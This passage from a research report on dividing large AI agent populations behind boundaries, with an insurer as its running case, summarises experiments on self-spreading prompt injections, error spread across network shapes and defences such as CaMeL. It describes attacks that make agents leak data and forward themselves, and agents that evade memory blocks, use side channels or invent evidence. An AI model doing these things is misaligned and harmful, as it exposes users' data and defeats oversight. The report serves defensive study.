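The fence cost the banks about £2.9 billion to set up and costs about £1.5 billion a year to run, according to figures they gave the panel. The Treasury had expected annual costs of between £1.8 billion and £3.9 billion.

Customers bore some of the burden. Ring-fenced banks may not lend to most financial firms, and the definition of a financial firm included high-street mortgage brokers and independent advisers that nobody had meant to exclude. One small business reported losing access to even a basic savings account. Banks also refused some permitted services because refusing was cheaper than checking. An agent gateway with a broad rule and a heavy penalty for mistakes could easily reject honest but unusual claims in the same way.

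The fence also affected markets it wasn't aimed at. *Side effects of separating retail and investment banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2026) found that banks put deposits confined to the retail side into mortgages. Borrowers got cheaper loans, but the large banks gained market share and smaller ones moved into riskier mortgages. The large banks also lent less to big companies. The panel had judged the effect on mortgage pricing minor at most. Chavaz and Elliott probably isolate the cause better, because they compare banks and loans that the reform affected to different degrees. An operator that measured only the groups it had separated would miss side effects like these.

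### Pressure on the boundary

Unlike springtails and servers, bankers look for ways around a boundary, and capable agents may too. The panel nevertheless found no evidence that banks were "tunnelling under" the fence. International investment banks could avoid the fence by keeping their UK deposits below £25 billion, the threshold at the time, but the amounts involved were immaterial.

This is encouraging, but it may depend on conditions that don't apply to agents. The panel partly credits diligent supervision by the Bank of England, and ring-fencing had been fully in force for only about three years. Bankers can also lose their careers for breaking the rules, while OpenAI's agents had no comparable reason for caution when they used a package repository as a message board.

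Bankers have instead pressed openly for changes to the fence. Some asked the government to let ring-fenced banks fund the rest of their groups without holding capital against the risk. HM Treasury refused in *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), saying that each side would come to depend more on the other, which the fence exists to prevent. But it proposed letting ring-fenced banks do some otherwise prohibited business, up to 10% of their assets weighted for credit risk. That could amount to £80 billion of new financing. The banking regulator also proposed deleting rules that restrict shared operational services. The Treasury closed its consultation on 8 September 2026 and expects to complete the new rules in 2027.

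The United States imposed a stricter separation in 1933, which weakened gradually until Congress repealed it in 1999. Each relaxation may have been reasonable, and so may each exception an agent requests. A claims agent held up at a gateway might ask an employee for direct access to the fraud group's files, give a convincing reason, and get permission. If 50 agents did this over a year, little of the boundary would be left, even though no agent had broken a rule. The Treasury's proposal suggests a partial remedy, since it caps the total allowance and makes banks publish how they use it. The insurer could likewise set one limit for all exceptions at a gateway and review them together.

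## Experiments on how errors and influence spread among AI agents

Studies of springtails, servers and banks provide only indirect evidence of how boundaries would work among AI agents, but researchers have also experimented on agents directly. In these experiments, the researchers control which agents can contact one another, introduce an error or other content into one or a few of them, and count how many others adopt it.

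### Can an instruction pass from agent to agent?

Two papers from 2024 introduced the idea. The researchers behind *Agent Smith* put a manipulated image into the memory of one simulated agent, and the image spread as agents interacted in pairs. *Prompt Infection* described text that replicates between agents in a similar way. Wu and colleagues cite both as examples of how a local fault can become a problem for a whole network. In September 2026 OpenAI published a report titled *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*, which *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) cites. (A prompt injection is text that gets an agent to follow instructions its operator never gave.)

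Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. Each agent worked for a person, and the agents posted in a forum, messaged one another and traded goods. The testers sent a single hostile message to one agent. It reached all six agents in the test group, and each gave away private data and then forwarded the message to another agent it chose. The message circulated for over twelve minutes and used more than 100 model calls, until the agents hit their action limits.

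Each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so the reproduction number R could not exceed one and the outbreak could not grow. It didn't die out either, because every agent complied, and those that had already complied did so again.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) measured how reliably such material survives many steps. The researchers first used an automated process to evolve texts that spread well, mostly on Claude Haiku 4.5. An affected agent then met a fresh one and they exchanged messages. Afterwards the system wiped their conversation, so only what the agents had saved in files carried over to the next meeting.

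With the texts that were best at getting agents to carry out an action, the first agent passed the material on in 61% of attempts. For agents affected later, the rate depended on where they had saved it. The 88% that had saved it in the file holding their standing instructions passed it on 55% of the time, compared with 17% for those that had saved it elsewhere. The average for these later agents is about 50%, so by the formula R = d × q the material would keep spreading if each affected agent met more than two fresh ones. Operators could lower the rate at which agents pass the material on by not letting them edit their own standing instructions.

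Beliefs survived less well than actions, because each agent retold them in its own words. In one chain, a text promoting American dominance turned into a remark about the Linux computers the agents ran on, but the agents kept passing it along.

The spread was also easy to stop. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune, even when the researchers bred new texts to get around the warning. Warned agents often persuaded affected ones to clean up their files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted without any warning, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with work to do spread the ideas less, mainly because they got distracted and forgot. On a local imitation of Moltbook, the social platform for agents, the breeding process produced no text that spread successfully by itself. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found several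 attempts to spread such texts on the real Moltbook, but none was very successful.

They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, takes the results to show that such spread is easy to mitigate for now, but adds that they may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would really arise among agents. The warning is still an obvious first step for the insurer, because it costs almost nothing and can go to every agent in every group. Vaccination worked best when distributed this way in the model of Ball and colleagues.

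A warning might be less effective against harmful work that doesn't look like an attempt to spread an idea. Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 ordinary tasks, then had them resume work from records that were already heading towards a prohibited action. Across four model configurations, the agents did something prohibited in 0–5% of the ordinary tasks and 40–95% of the resumed ones. They were also 5 to 45 percentage points more likely to go along with the resumed work than with a direct request for the same harmful action. An agent that rarely starts prohibited work may therefore still continue it quite readily. The researchers wrote the harmful records directly into the agents' context, so an ordinary message from another agent might have less effect.

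### One error in a small team

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of network shapes. Its experiments used teams of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each shape. In the star, four agents exchanged messages with a central one. In the chain, each agent's output went only to the next agent. In the complete network, every agent read every other agent's output. A fourth shape was a chain in which each link had a 30% chance of also running backwards.

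The researchers planted a random codeword and counted an agent as affected once the exact codeword appeared in its output. They then estimated the chance that an affected agent passes the codeword along a given link in one round:

| Network of five agents | Affected at the end | Estimated chance per link and round |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 100% | 0.67 |
| Complete | 98% | 0.37 |
| One-way chain | 92% | 0.92 |
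| Chain with some links back | 82% | 0.85 |

In theory, the codeword should spread at first if this chance, multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of the network of links, exceeds the rate at which agents drop the codeword. The eigenvalue is 2 for the star and 4 for the complete network, so the products are 1.34 and 1.48. Agents dropped the codeword at estimated rates of at most 0.025, so both networks were far above the threshold.

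The two products are close, although the complete network has two and a half times as many links. Agents that read four colleagues were less likely to repeat what any one of them wrote. This resembles the case in which each agent's total exposure is fixed and extra links add little risk, but a test with five agents is only weak evidence for it.

The one-way chain has an eigenvalue of zero because no link leads back, so the formula predicts no growth. Yet 92% of the agents ended up with the codeword. The eigenvalue only shows whether spread can sustain itself, and in a short chain, such as one behind a one-way gateway, a single pass is enough to reach every agent downstream. The match between theory and experiment is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers fitted two parameters to four points per network.

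They then planted a more realistic error, an outdated notice about where some data was stored. They gave it to the first agent in each of six widely used agent frameworks, with three or four agents per team. In five frameworks every agent came to rely on the notice, and in the sixth 89% did. Several teams had an agent assigned to review the others' work, but it didn't reliably stop the error.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it entered. In two frameworks built as stars, an error planted in the central agent reached the whole team, while one planted in a worker led to infection rates of only 16% and 10%. If an error is equally likely to start with any of four agents, the average infection rate is about 37% in the first framework and 32% in the second. A star therefore contains random errors fairly well but does not protect against an attacker who can reach the central agent.

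The outcome depended on more than shape, however. In a further test, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims that looked like routine official messages. The claims almost always affected the team's final product in one of the star frameworks, but did so in only 32–52% of cases in the other. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to how each framework routes and reuses messages, which a chart of the insurer's links wouldn't show.

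Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested a communication bottleneck. They ran teams of six coding agents for 30 turns each, with one agent instructed to promote a belief. That agent could message everyone in one arrangement, but only one teammate in the other, who could message the rest. Another model judged from each agent's saved notes whether it had adopted the belief. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, adoption was much lower behind the bottleneck, because the belief usually failed to spread from that one teammate to the others.

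Of these tests, this one most resembles a partition with a gateway, and the agent at the bottleneck had no instructions to filter anything. But the researchers had bred the texts in teams where every agent could be reached directly. When they later selected texts for surviving two steps, some survived many more. A bottleneck may be much less effective against texts adapted to get through it.

### Norms and cascades among thousands of agents

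*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) replaced each agent with a table of probabilities, because running thousands of live models through many rounds is expensive. Earlier researchers had extracted the tables from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 and checked them against the live models. Between 1,000 and 100,000 simulated agents met in pairs, and each agent chose one of two words, trying to match its partner. Its choice depended on its last five meetings.

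The experiment compared four networks. In the first, every agent could meet every other. The second had a few hubs with many links and an average of about nine links per agent, the third had weaker hubs and an average of about five, and the fourth gave every agent exactly four. Agents running three of the four models agreed fastest when everyone could meet everyone and slowest with four links each, which took up to 12 times as long. Much of that delay disappeared when each agent had 16 links. Llama agents followed no consistent pattern. Slower agreement is a disadvantage when the operator wants a common convention, but it gives the operator more time to notice a bad one.

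Occasionally the network changed the result. Agents based on GPT-4o settled on "tall" over "short" in nearly every run when any agent could meet any other, but on "short" in nearly every run when each had four links. Testing the insurer's agents in one open group could therefore mislead us about how they would behave once divided.

Passaro and colleagues also measured how hard it is to overturn a norm. They started with 10,000 agents that had agreed on one word and replaced some with committed agents, which always said the other word and never changed their minds. The median share needed to flip the population depended heavily on where the committed agents sat:

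| Position of committed agents | Network with strong hubs | Network with weak hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

The order was the same in every condition, which is consistent with earlier theory about committed minorities. The number of committed agents needed to change the norm varied widely. In some Llama cases, between 1 and 32 out of 10,000 were enough, while in seven other cases the norm changed only when every agent was committed. Theory can help the insurer decide which agents to protect first, but not how many compromised agents it can tolerate.

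Populations were often harder to sway when every agent could meet every other. With Phi-4, randomly placed committed agents had to make up 29% of such a population to overturn the more popular word, but only 13% when each agent had four links. This is probably because a committed agent has more influence when it is one of only four contacts. With Llama, the more popular words were easier to overturn when everyone could meet, requiring 24% rather than 31%. None of these networks had separate groups, so the insurer can learn more from the experiment about its coordinators than about its boundaries.

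Baumann and Starnini simulated 1,000 agents with live calls to a small model, mistral:7b. They tested how four political posts spread on three networks: one with an average of two links per agent, one with an average of five, and one with hubs. For each post and network, they tried 12 numbers of initial sharers, with 100 runs each. In the network with hubs, 6–15% of agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach half the population, depending on the post. In the network with an average of five links per agent, the range was 6–21%. The content of the post therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between these two networks.

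The choice of post mattered most where agents had few contacts. Among agents with three contacts, a single sharer led 82% to share a post about gun rights, but at most 23% to share any of the other posts. In the sparsest network, the gun-rights post jumped to 73% of the population when only 1.6% shared it initially. The spread of the other three posts grew gradually with the number of initial sharers.

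Baumann and Starnini's equations predicted these tipping points well when they used responses measured separately for each number of contacts. When the responses were averaged into one curve, the equations predicted that posts would take over the hub network from almost no initial sharers, but in the live runs 6–15% of agents had to share at the start. An agent with five contacts can respond quite differently from a coordinator with 200, even if both run on the same model, so the insurer should test each agent with the number of contacts it will actually have.

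Attackers can fake the number of sources that support a claim. In one of Microsoft Research's tests, three accounts that the attacker controlled vouched for one another, and many agents that tried to check the story disclosed private information. In another, a false accusation drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence. Waiting to hear a claim from several sources protects an agent only if those sources are independent.

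Helpful norms spread through the same channels. One agent wrote a popular post about privacy, and others later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. A boundary that blocked the accusation might also have blocked this post. Microsoft's testers didn't vary who could contact whom, so their cases show what can happen on such a platform but not how much a different network would have changed the results.

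### Modular groups against a well-mixed population

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, compared a modular network with a well-mixed one that had the same number of links. Ten agents, all running on the small model qwen2.5:7b, played six kinds of game for 20 rounds. They couldn't send messages, but each one-way link let one agent see what another had done in earlier rounds. The researchers arranged 40 links in four ways: around hubs, evenly, well mixed, or as two clusters joined by a bridge (the modular network). They ran each arrangement 12 times per game and measured the group's total payoff.

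The two clusters did worst in all three games where an agent's own interest conflicted with the group's, with payoffs 13–33% below those of the best arrangement. In the two games that only required coordination, the arrangement made no significant difference. In a game where agents could keep their money or pay into a common fund, the group did best when nobody could see anyone else's choices, because agents mostly copied low contributions when they could see them.

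This seems to be evidence against dividing agents into groups. Ilami and Heydari suggest that each cluster settled into its own selfish habits and had too little contact with the rest of the network to correct them. They can't be sure that the clustering was responsible, because several other features of the networks changed along with it.

But every agent in these games had a reason to be selfish from the first round, so there was no outside error for a boundary to contain. The insurer can face both kinds of problem. If a forged rule arrives in one letter, a boundary may keep it among the claims agents. If all 1,000 agents are under pressure to close cases quickly, each group may start cutting corners on its own, and the boundaries would make the overall harm harder for the agents to see. That problem needs better incentives and company-wide feedback, and smaller groups could make it worse.

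### Are central hubs safer?

The studies seem to disagree about hubs, but they tested different dangers and measured different things:

| Study | Danger | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | One error in a star | Infection rate in the team | 100% from the centre, 10–16% from a worker |
| Passaro and colleagues | Committed agents pushing a new norm | Share needed to overturn the old one | Lowest when they occupy the hubs |
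| Baumann and Starnini | A post with random initial sharers | Initial sharers needed to reach half the agents | Generally lower in the network with hubs |
| Ilami and Heydari | Selfish behaviour open to all | Group payoff | Network with hubs tended to do best |

Much of the difference comes from where the problem starts. A compromised hub reaches every agent, but a sound hub can stop an error that has to pass through it. In the star teams, the central agent usually didn't pass on a worker's mistake. In the sharing experiment, hubs amplified the spread because agents with many contacts shared a post after a smaller fraction of those contacts had shared it.

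The effect of hubs also depends on the task. Agents that had shared a post couldn't take it back, so every hub that shared it remained a source. In the word game, agents could return to the old word, and a hub whose neighbors still used it had good reason to. This may be why, with GPT-4o and Phi-4, it took more randomly placed committed agents to replace the old word in the network with strong hubs than in the one where every agent had four links. In the games of Ilami and Heydari, the group lacked information about the whole, which hubs are good at spreading.

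The worst arrangement for the insurer would be a coordinator that both reads customers' letters and sends instructions to all 20 groups. A coordinator that receives only checked material could limit the damage from mistakes elsewhere. The experiments don't show how much checking would be enough.

### What small, short tests can miss

In a complete network of five agents, the first agent with an error reaches all the others in a single round. The error soon has no new agents to reach, so the result looks much the same whether an agent with unlimited contacts would affect five others or 500. Such a test can show that an error spreads, but it is a poor way to find the threshold at which spread becomes self-sustaining.

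Small tests can also make agents look immune when they aren't. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of adopting a bad instruction. In a team of six, 20 runs that each start with one affected agent would produce about 100 exposures, with a 37% chance that no recipient adopts the instruction. But if each affected agent in a large company reaches 200 others, it would pass the instruction on to two of them on average (R = 2), so the instruction could spread through the whole population. To rule out adoption rates that matter for a coordinator, the insurer would need hundreds of exposures for each kind of message.

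A codeword is also an odd stand-in for an error because it has no meaning. Agents have no reason to object to it, so the test measures how faithfully they copy text more than whether they believe it. Searching for exact matches would also miss a false claim that agents had reworded. Real errors may spread less than codewords because agents can see that they are wrong, or more because agents find them useful. The texts of Papadopoulos and colleagues have the opposite problem, since the researchers selected them for spreading well and ordinary mistakes aren't selected that way.

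Xie and colleagues estimated near-zero correction rates, but five rounds leave little time for anyone to notice a mistake, so these estimates may be weak evidence about a population that works for weeks under human supervision. Long runs also give errors more time to become entrenched. Errors that the same researchers corrected at the second step of a job had affected one round of work on average, while those corrected at the sixth step had affected almost four.

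The studies with 1,000 or more agents reach that size by using simpler agents. The agents pick one of two words, for example, or answer yes or no to a post. They don't rewrite reports, use tools or remember disputes from a month earlier. Many of the models are also old or small. More capable models might be better at recognising a bad instruction, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was, but they might also be better at persuading one another.

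Most importantly, the researchers chose the links between agents, and in most of the tests the agents could not add new ones. Real networks can contain links that nobody intended. Wu and colleagues used a common tool for testing coding agents, with its default settings, to start two supposedly separate environments, and passed three new messages from one to the other. The researchers had to supply the address themselves, but a capable agent that is stuck on its task may search for one.

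## Experiments on what barriers between agents achieve and cost

Most of the experiments on how attacks spread left the agents undefended. Other researchers have put barriers between agents and measured how many attacks still succeed and how much ordinary work the agents still finish.

### Where a barrier can stand

An operator can place a barrier around an agent's actions, memory, tools, messages or permissions. Jing and colleagues classify failures by the first boundary to fail. If a poisoned web page leads an agent to send a hostile message to another agent, they count this as a failure between the system and its environment, with the message as a later stage. Crossing a boundary is a failure only when something arrives with more trust or authority than the boundary allows, as when an agent treats a sentence in a customer's letter as an instruction.

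Jing and colleagues also find that researchers have fairly mature tests for hostile user input and hostile outside content, but have studied isolation between agents, control over actions and recovery of corrupted memory less systematically. Many of the measurements therefore concern one agent and a piece of outside text, and the insurer has to judge how far they apply to 1,000 agents.

### Separating the plan from untrusted data

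CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, puts barriers around tools and permissions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose an employee asks the insurer's agent to read the letter on claim 4417 and pay the repair bill. One model, the planner, sees this request but not the letter. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, extracts the amount, looks up the customer's bank account and makes the payment. A second model reads the letter and returns the amount, but it has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. Hidden instructions in the letter cannot add a step to the program, because the planner writes it without seeing the letter.

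They could still change the amount. The interpreter therefore tags every value with its source and permitted readers, and new values inherit the tags of the values they came from. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags. One policy might allow payments only to account numbers from the customer database, and another might require a person to approve any amount that came from a letter.

Tests on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks, suggest that this protects well but can greatly reduce how many tasks the agent completes. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. The SecureClaw system, which lets the agent choose each step after seeing the last result, completed 59 and let a small share of attacks through. Progent, which checks each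 tool call against permission rules, also completed 59, but 20 more attacks succeeded against it than against SecureClaw.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), by contrast, reports that CaMeL stops nearly all these attacks with comparable task performance. Differences in models and set-up may explain part of the gap. CaMeL's planner writes its program before it sees any tool output, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, added these descriptions and tested five models on 112 professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

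CaMeL's policy checks matter as much as its split between models. In the reruns described in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks of one kind succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5 when the checks were off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became far less useful. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that could carry out an instruction for any tool, so without policy checks the attacker's text could supply the instruction. The insurer would have the same problem if an employee told an agent to do whatever the assessor's report recommends, because the report would be both data and instruction.

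Tags also have trouble following influence that leaves no copied text. A hostile letter might lead an agent to choose a different rule, or to save a conclusion that affects its work next week. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents a tool that traces such effects through paraphrases, decisions and stored memory. It works offline, so it could help the insurer investigate a false payment but would not stop one.

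### Checking actions before they happen

The usual barrier around an agent's actions is a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and networks the agent can reach. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits email, an agent under an attacker's influence can still send out private data in a plausible message.

A fixed plan can stop attacks that require an extra action. Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated an attack in which hostile public text makes a database agent open a private database. When every agent used CaMeL, the attack failed in all five trials, and the agents still answered every ordinary query correctly. Five trials are too few to show that such attacks rarely work, but the result is what one would expect from the design.

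Nikolaou and colleagues go further and check the plan before the agent does anything. Suppose the insurer requires the fraud group to approve every large payment. Their software turns the planner's program into a map of all the paths it could take, with a point for each tool call and a fork for each condition. A model checker, a program that searches such maps exhaustively, then tests the rule

Always (large payment ⇒ fraud approval)

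If any path reaches a large payment without approval, the checker returns that path and the planner uses it to repair the plan. CaMeL alone would find the missing approval only at the payment step, after the agents had done the rest of the work. However, the map treats every loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so the checker also rejects some safe plans. Rules that depend on actual values, such as the name of the person receiving a file, still can't be checked until the program runs.

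Planning in advance is harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version of CaMeL that settles the plan before the agent sees the screen. It used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an undefended agent. A version of another system, Fides, used 29.6 times as many because it resent the whole history to the planner at every step. Attackers could still mislead the CaMeL version with a fake cookie banner or altered pixels. Adding a check that compared the screenshot with the page's code raised token use to 6.57 times the undefended level, and the altered pixels still got past it.

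### Keeping memories apart

Some systems label a whole agent instead of each value. Once such an agent reads untrusted data, it can permanently lose permission for later steps, much as programs do under the high water mark policy. *APPA* (2026) proposes that the agent start a confined helper to read the data and return an answer in a fixed format, so that the data never enters the main agent's memory.

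*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this separation by default. When the main agent needs something from a letter, it starts a worker with its own memory. The worker calls the tool, reads the letter and, if necessary, starts workers under it. It returns a few fields, such as a date and an amount. Ordinary software checks that the fields have the right format before the main agent sees them, and the rest of the letter stays in the worker's memory.

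Without this barrier, an instruction that enters an agent's memory early has several chances to work. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 61% of the time when they arrived with the first call, 15% with the second, 6% with the third and never with the fourth. Memory may not be the only cause of this decline, since different tasks probably expose agents to attacks at different points.

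Isolation alone cut the rate of successful attacks from 30.66% to 2.19%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 63.54% to 56.10%. The full system, which also checks risky tool calls and cleans suspicious text, cut successful attacks to 0.78% and completed 64.36% of ordinary tasks, about the same as with no defence. Wen and colleagues argue that agents also reason better when irrelevant tool output doesn't fill their memory. If so, isolation may offset some of the harm it does to ordinary tasks. But a false amount in the correct format still gets through, as it does with the forms between the insurer's groups.

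Commercial memory services often separate data less strictly. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), Mem0 keeps all users' memories in one physical database and separates them by filtering each search by user, agent, session or application. If the insurer used such a service for all 20 groups, the partition would depend on every search including the right identifier.

Agents can also get around a block on memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents with harmful goals left those goals for later agents to pursue. When the researchers disabled the memory interface, some agents used shared files instead. A monitor that watches only one route would similarly miss activity on the others, so the monitor in *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) tracks messages, memory, tools and actions together. It adds less than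 1% to running time, but it detects a cascade already under way and doesn't prevent the first failure.

### Messages between protected agents

Protecting every agent individually doesn't necessarily protect the population. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each of three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, a coordinator had them summarised, and a notification agent sent the message. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

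The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans because their planners never saw the records. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planner treats everything in a request as trusted. That planner read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if one tool returns untrusted data and agents can freely include tool results in their requests. The encryption device that leaked its secret had the same kind of flaw, since each part was safe until somebody connected them.

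Their solution gives each request two parts. One contains the instruction, which the interpreter rejects if any of its text came from a tool. The other contains sealed values, which the receiving agent's program can use but its planner cannot read. The coordinator can then write "send this summary to Julie" and attach the summary separately. Tool results can still determine which planned branch the program takes, but they can't create new ones.

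The researchers tested this on 949 attacks per model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with two-part requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two-part requests lowered success on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. Most of the loss therefore comes from using CaMeL at all. For those two models, the whole arrangement reduced useful work by about 14 points to stop attacks that seldom succeeded anyway. That loss looks too large for the protection gained, though the experiment may understate the protection because it used a fixed set of attacks. In a large test that Peters-Gill and colleagues cite, attackers who adapt to their target had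 some success against every leading model. The barrier would help the insurer most where outsiders write the text and a single mistake is expensive.

A gateway can also inspect the content of messages. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) tested this on a chain of four agents: a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model, with separate instructions and memories. Wang planted false facts, preferences or instructions in the planner only and ran the chain 100 times for each defence. Without any checks, the planted material appeared in the planner's output in 40 runs, the executor's in 47, the specialist's in 72 and the validator's in 75, so calling the last agent a validator gave no protection. The material could evidently influence later agents even when it didn't appear in the planner's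 own output.

Checking the output at every boundary reduced contamination of the final output from 75% to 0%, but at least one agent was still affected in 60 of the 100 runs.

These checks compared outputs with references produced before the contamination. The insurer would rarely have such references, because a company with a correct answer for every claim would have little need for the agents. Wang also tried a check that needs no reference, in which a fresh copy of the model with a clean memory reviews the answer. In tests on eight models, outside the four-agent chain, this reduced contamination by 20–79%, with a median of 36.5%. The paper doesn't report how much useful work is lost when every boundary is checked.

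### What agents lose by working apart

Barriers also block useful exchange. Anthropic had agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws under two arrangements. In one, 45 agents had their own virtual machines and a shared forum, where they reviewed one another's findings, and another agent decided which flaws were new and valid. In the other, agents worked independently on sections of code that the researchers assigned to them. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the agents with a forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

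The forum agents found about 10 flaws per million tokens and the separate agents about 3, but the comparison is unfair to the separate agents, which were allowed to search only the core code. About half of the 266 flaws the forum agents found were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The forum agents could choose where to search as well as talk to one another, so the experiment doesn't show how much the talking contributed.

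Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the separate agents found nine that the larger group missed, even though the larger group used four times as many tokens. Agents in the forum built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, while the separate agents had to search assigned sections, including places they might not have chosen. An operator with a big enough budget could use both arrangements. The insurer, for example, might let most of its fraud agents share leads and give a few others random claims to examine alone.

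These agents didn't depend on one another's work, but the swarms of 10 to 80 agents that Anthropic asked to build a computer game in 12 hours had to combine their code. With 80 agents, the older models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, mainly because their agents in effect partitioned the project by each keeping to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code extensively and completed most changes, and none of the models made a good game.

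Dividing information among agents can lead to worse decisions even when they are free to talk. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while the facts favouring the better one were scattered among them. With most models, groups chose correctly in only 17–36% of cases, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases. If the insurer divides the evidence on a claim among several groups for privacy, they probably can't reliably combine it through discussion.

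### Which tasks gain from coordination

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with several kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and structure, using the same tools and similar computing budgets. The separate agents couldn't communicate, and the system simply joined their answers together without comparing them. Other teams had a coordinator, or discussed the problem openly. The figures for teams show the change relative to one agent's success rate:

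| Task | One agent's success | Separate agents | Coordinator | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

In a sixth set of tasks, done on the command line, separate agents did slightly better than one agent, and a team with a coordinator did 19% worse.

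Teams did better at financial analysis because their agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. In Minecraft, one agent could craft an object by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and pressing a button. A team split the trivial steps of researching the recipe and checking the inventory between two agents, and used up its budget on messages. The insurer's claims work contains both kinds of task. Separate agents can check a garage's prices and a customer's history in parallel, but a calculation in which each step depends on the previous result is better left to a single agent.

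Kim and colleagues also found that teams rarely helped once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This was their most robust result, although it had exceptions among the office tasks. Their full formula explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it is more useful for choosing between structures than for predicting how well one will do. The tests used models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models would pass the 45% mark on more of the same tasks, leaving fewer reasons to use a team.

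Coordination becomes expensive as teams grow. One agent took an average of 7 turns per task, separate agents took 11, and teams with a coordinator or open discussion took 26–28. Across team sizes, the number of turns T for n agents roughly followed

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, a team of ten needs about 157 turns, while two teams of five need about 103 in total. So although partitioning can add work, it can also save work when the teams seldom need each other. The formula comes from teams of up to four, so these figures are rough. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. By contrast, Anthropic's 45 flaw-finders kept finding flaws at a steady rate, probably because they could work without waiting for one another. The insurer's groups of 50 may be fine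 for handling separate claims but much too large for writing one program.

### Do separate agents make more errors?

Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for agents in open discussion and 4.4 for agents with a coordinator. These figures are weaker evidence against isolation than they appear, because they measure how much extra work coordination failures caused, which the researchers estimated from the text of each run. Separate agents failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on about 53%, a ratio of only 1.2. Error amplification also no longer helped to predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

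The separate agents in Kim and colleagues' study couldn't pass errors to one another, but their mistakes still reached the final answer because nobody compared their results. A coordinator could notice a contradiction or an omission. Isolation and checking are therefore separate choices, and a system can combine them by having replicas vote without seeing one another's answers.

### Conflict over a shared server

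A missing boundary can also lead agents to obstruct one another, even without an attacker or a false claim. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite a program on a shared server, each in a different programming language and without knowing about the others. It watched them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times per model.

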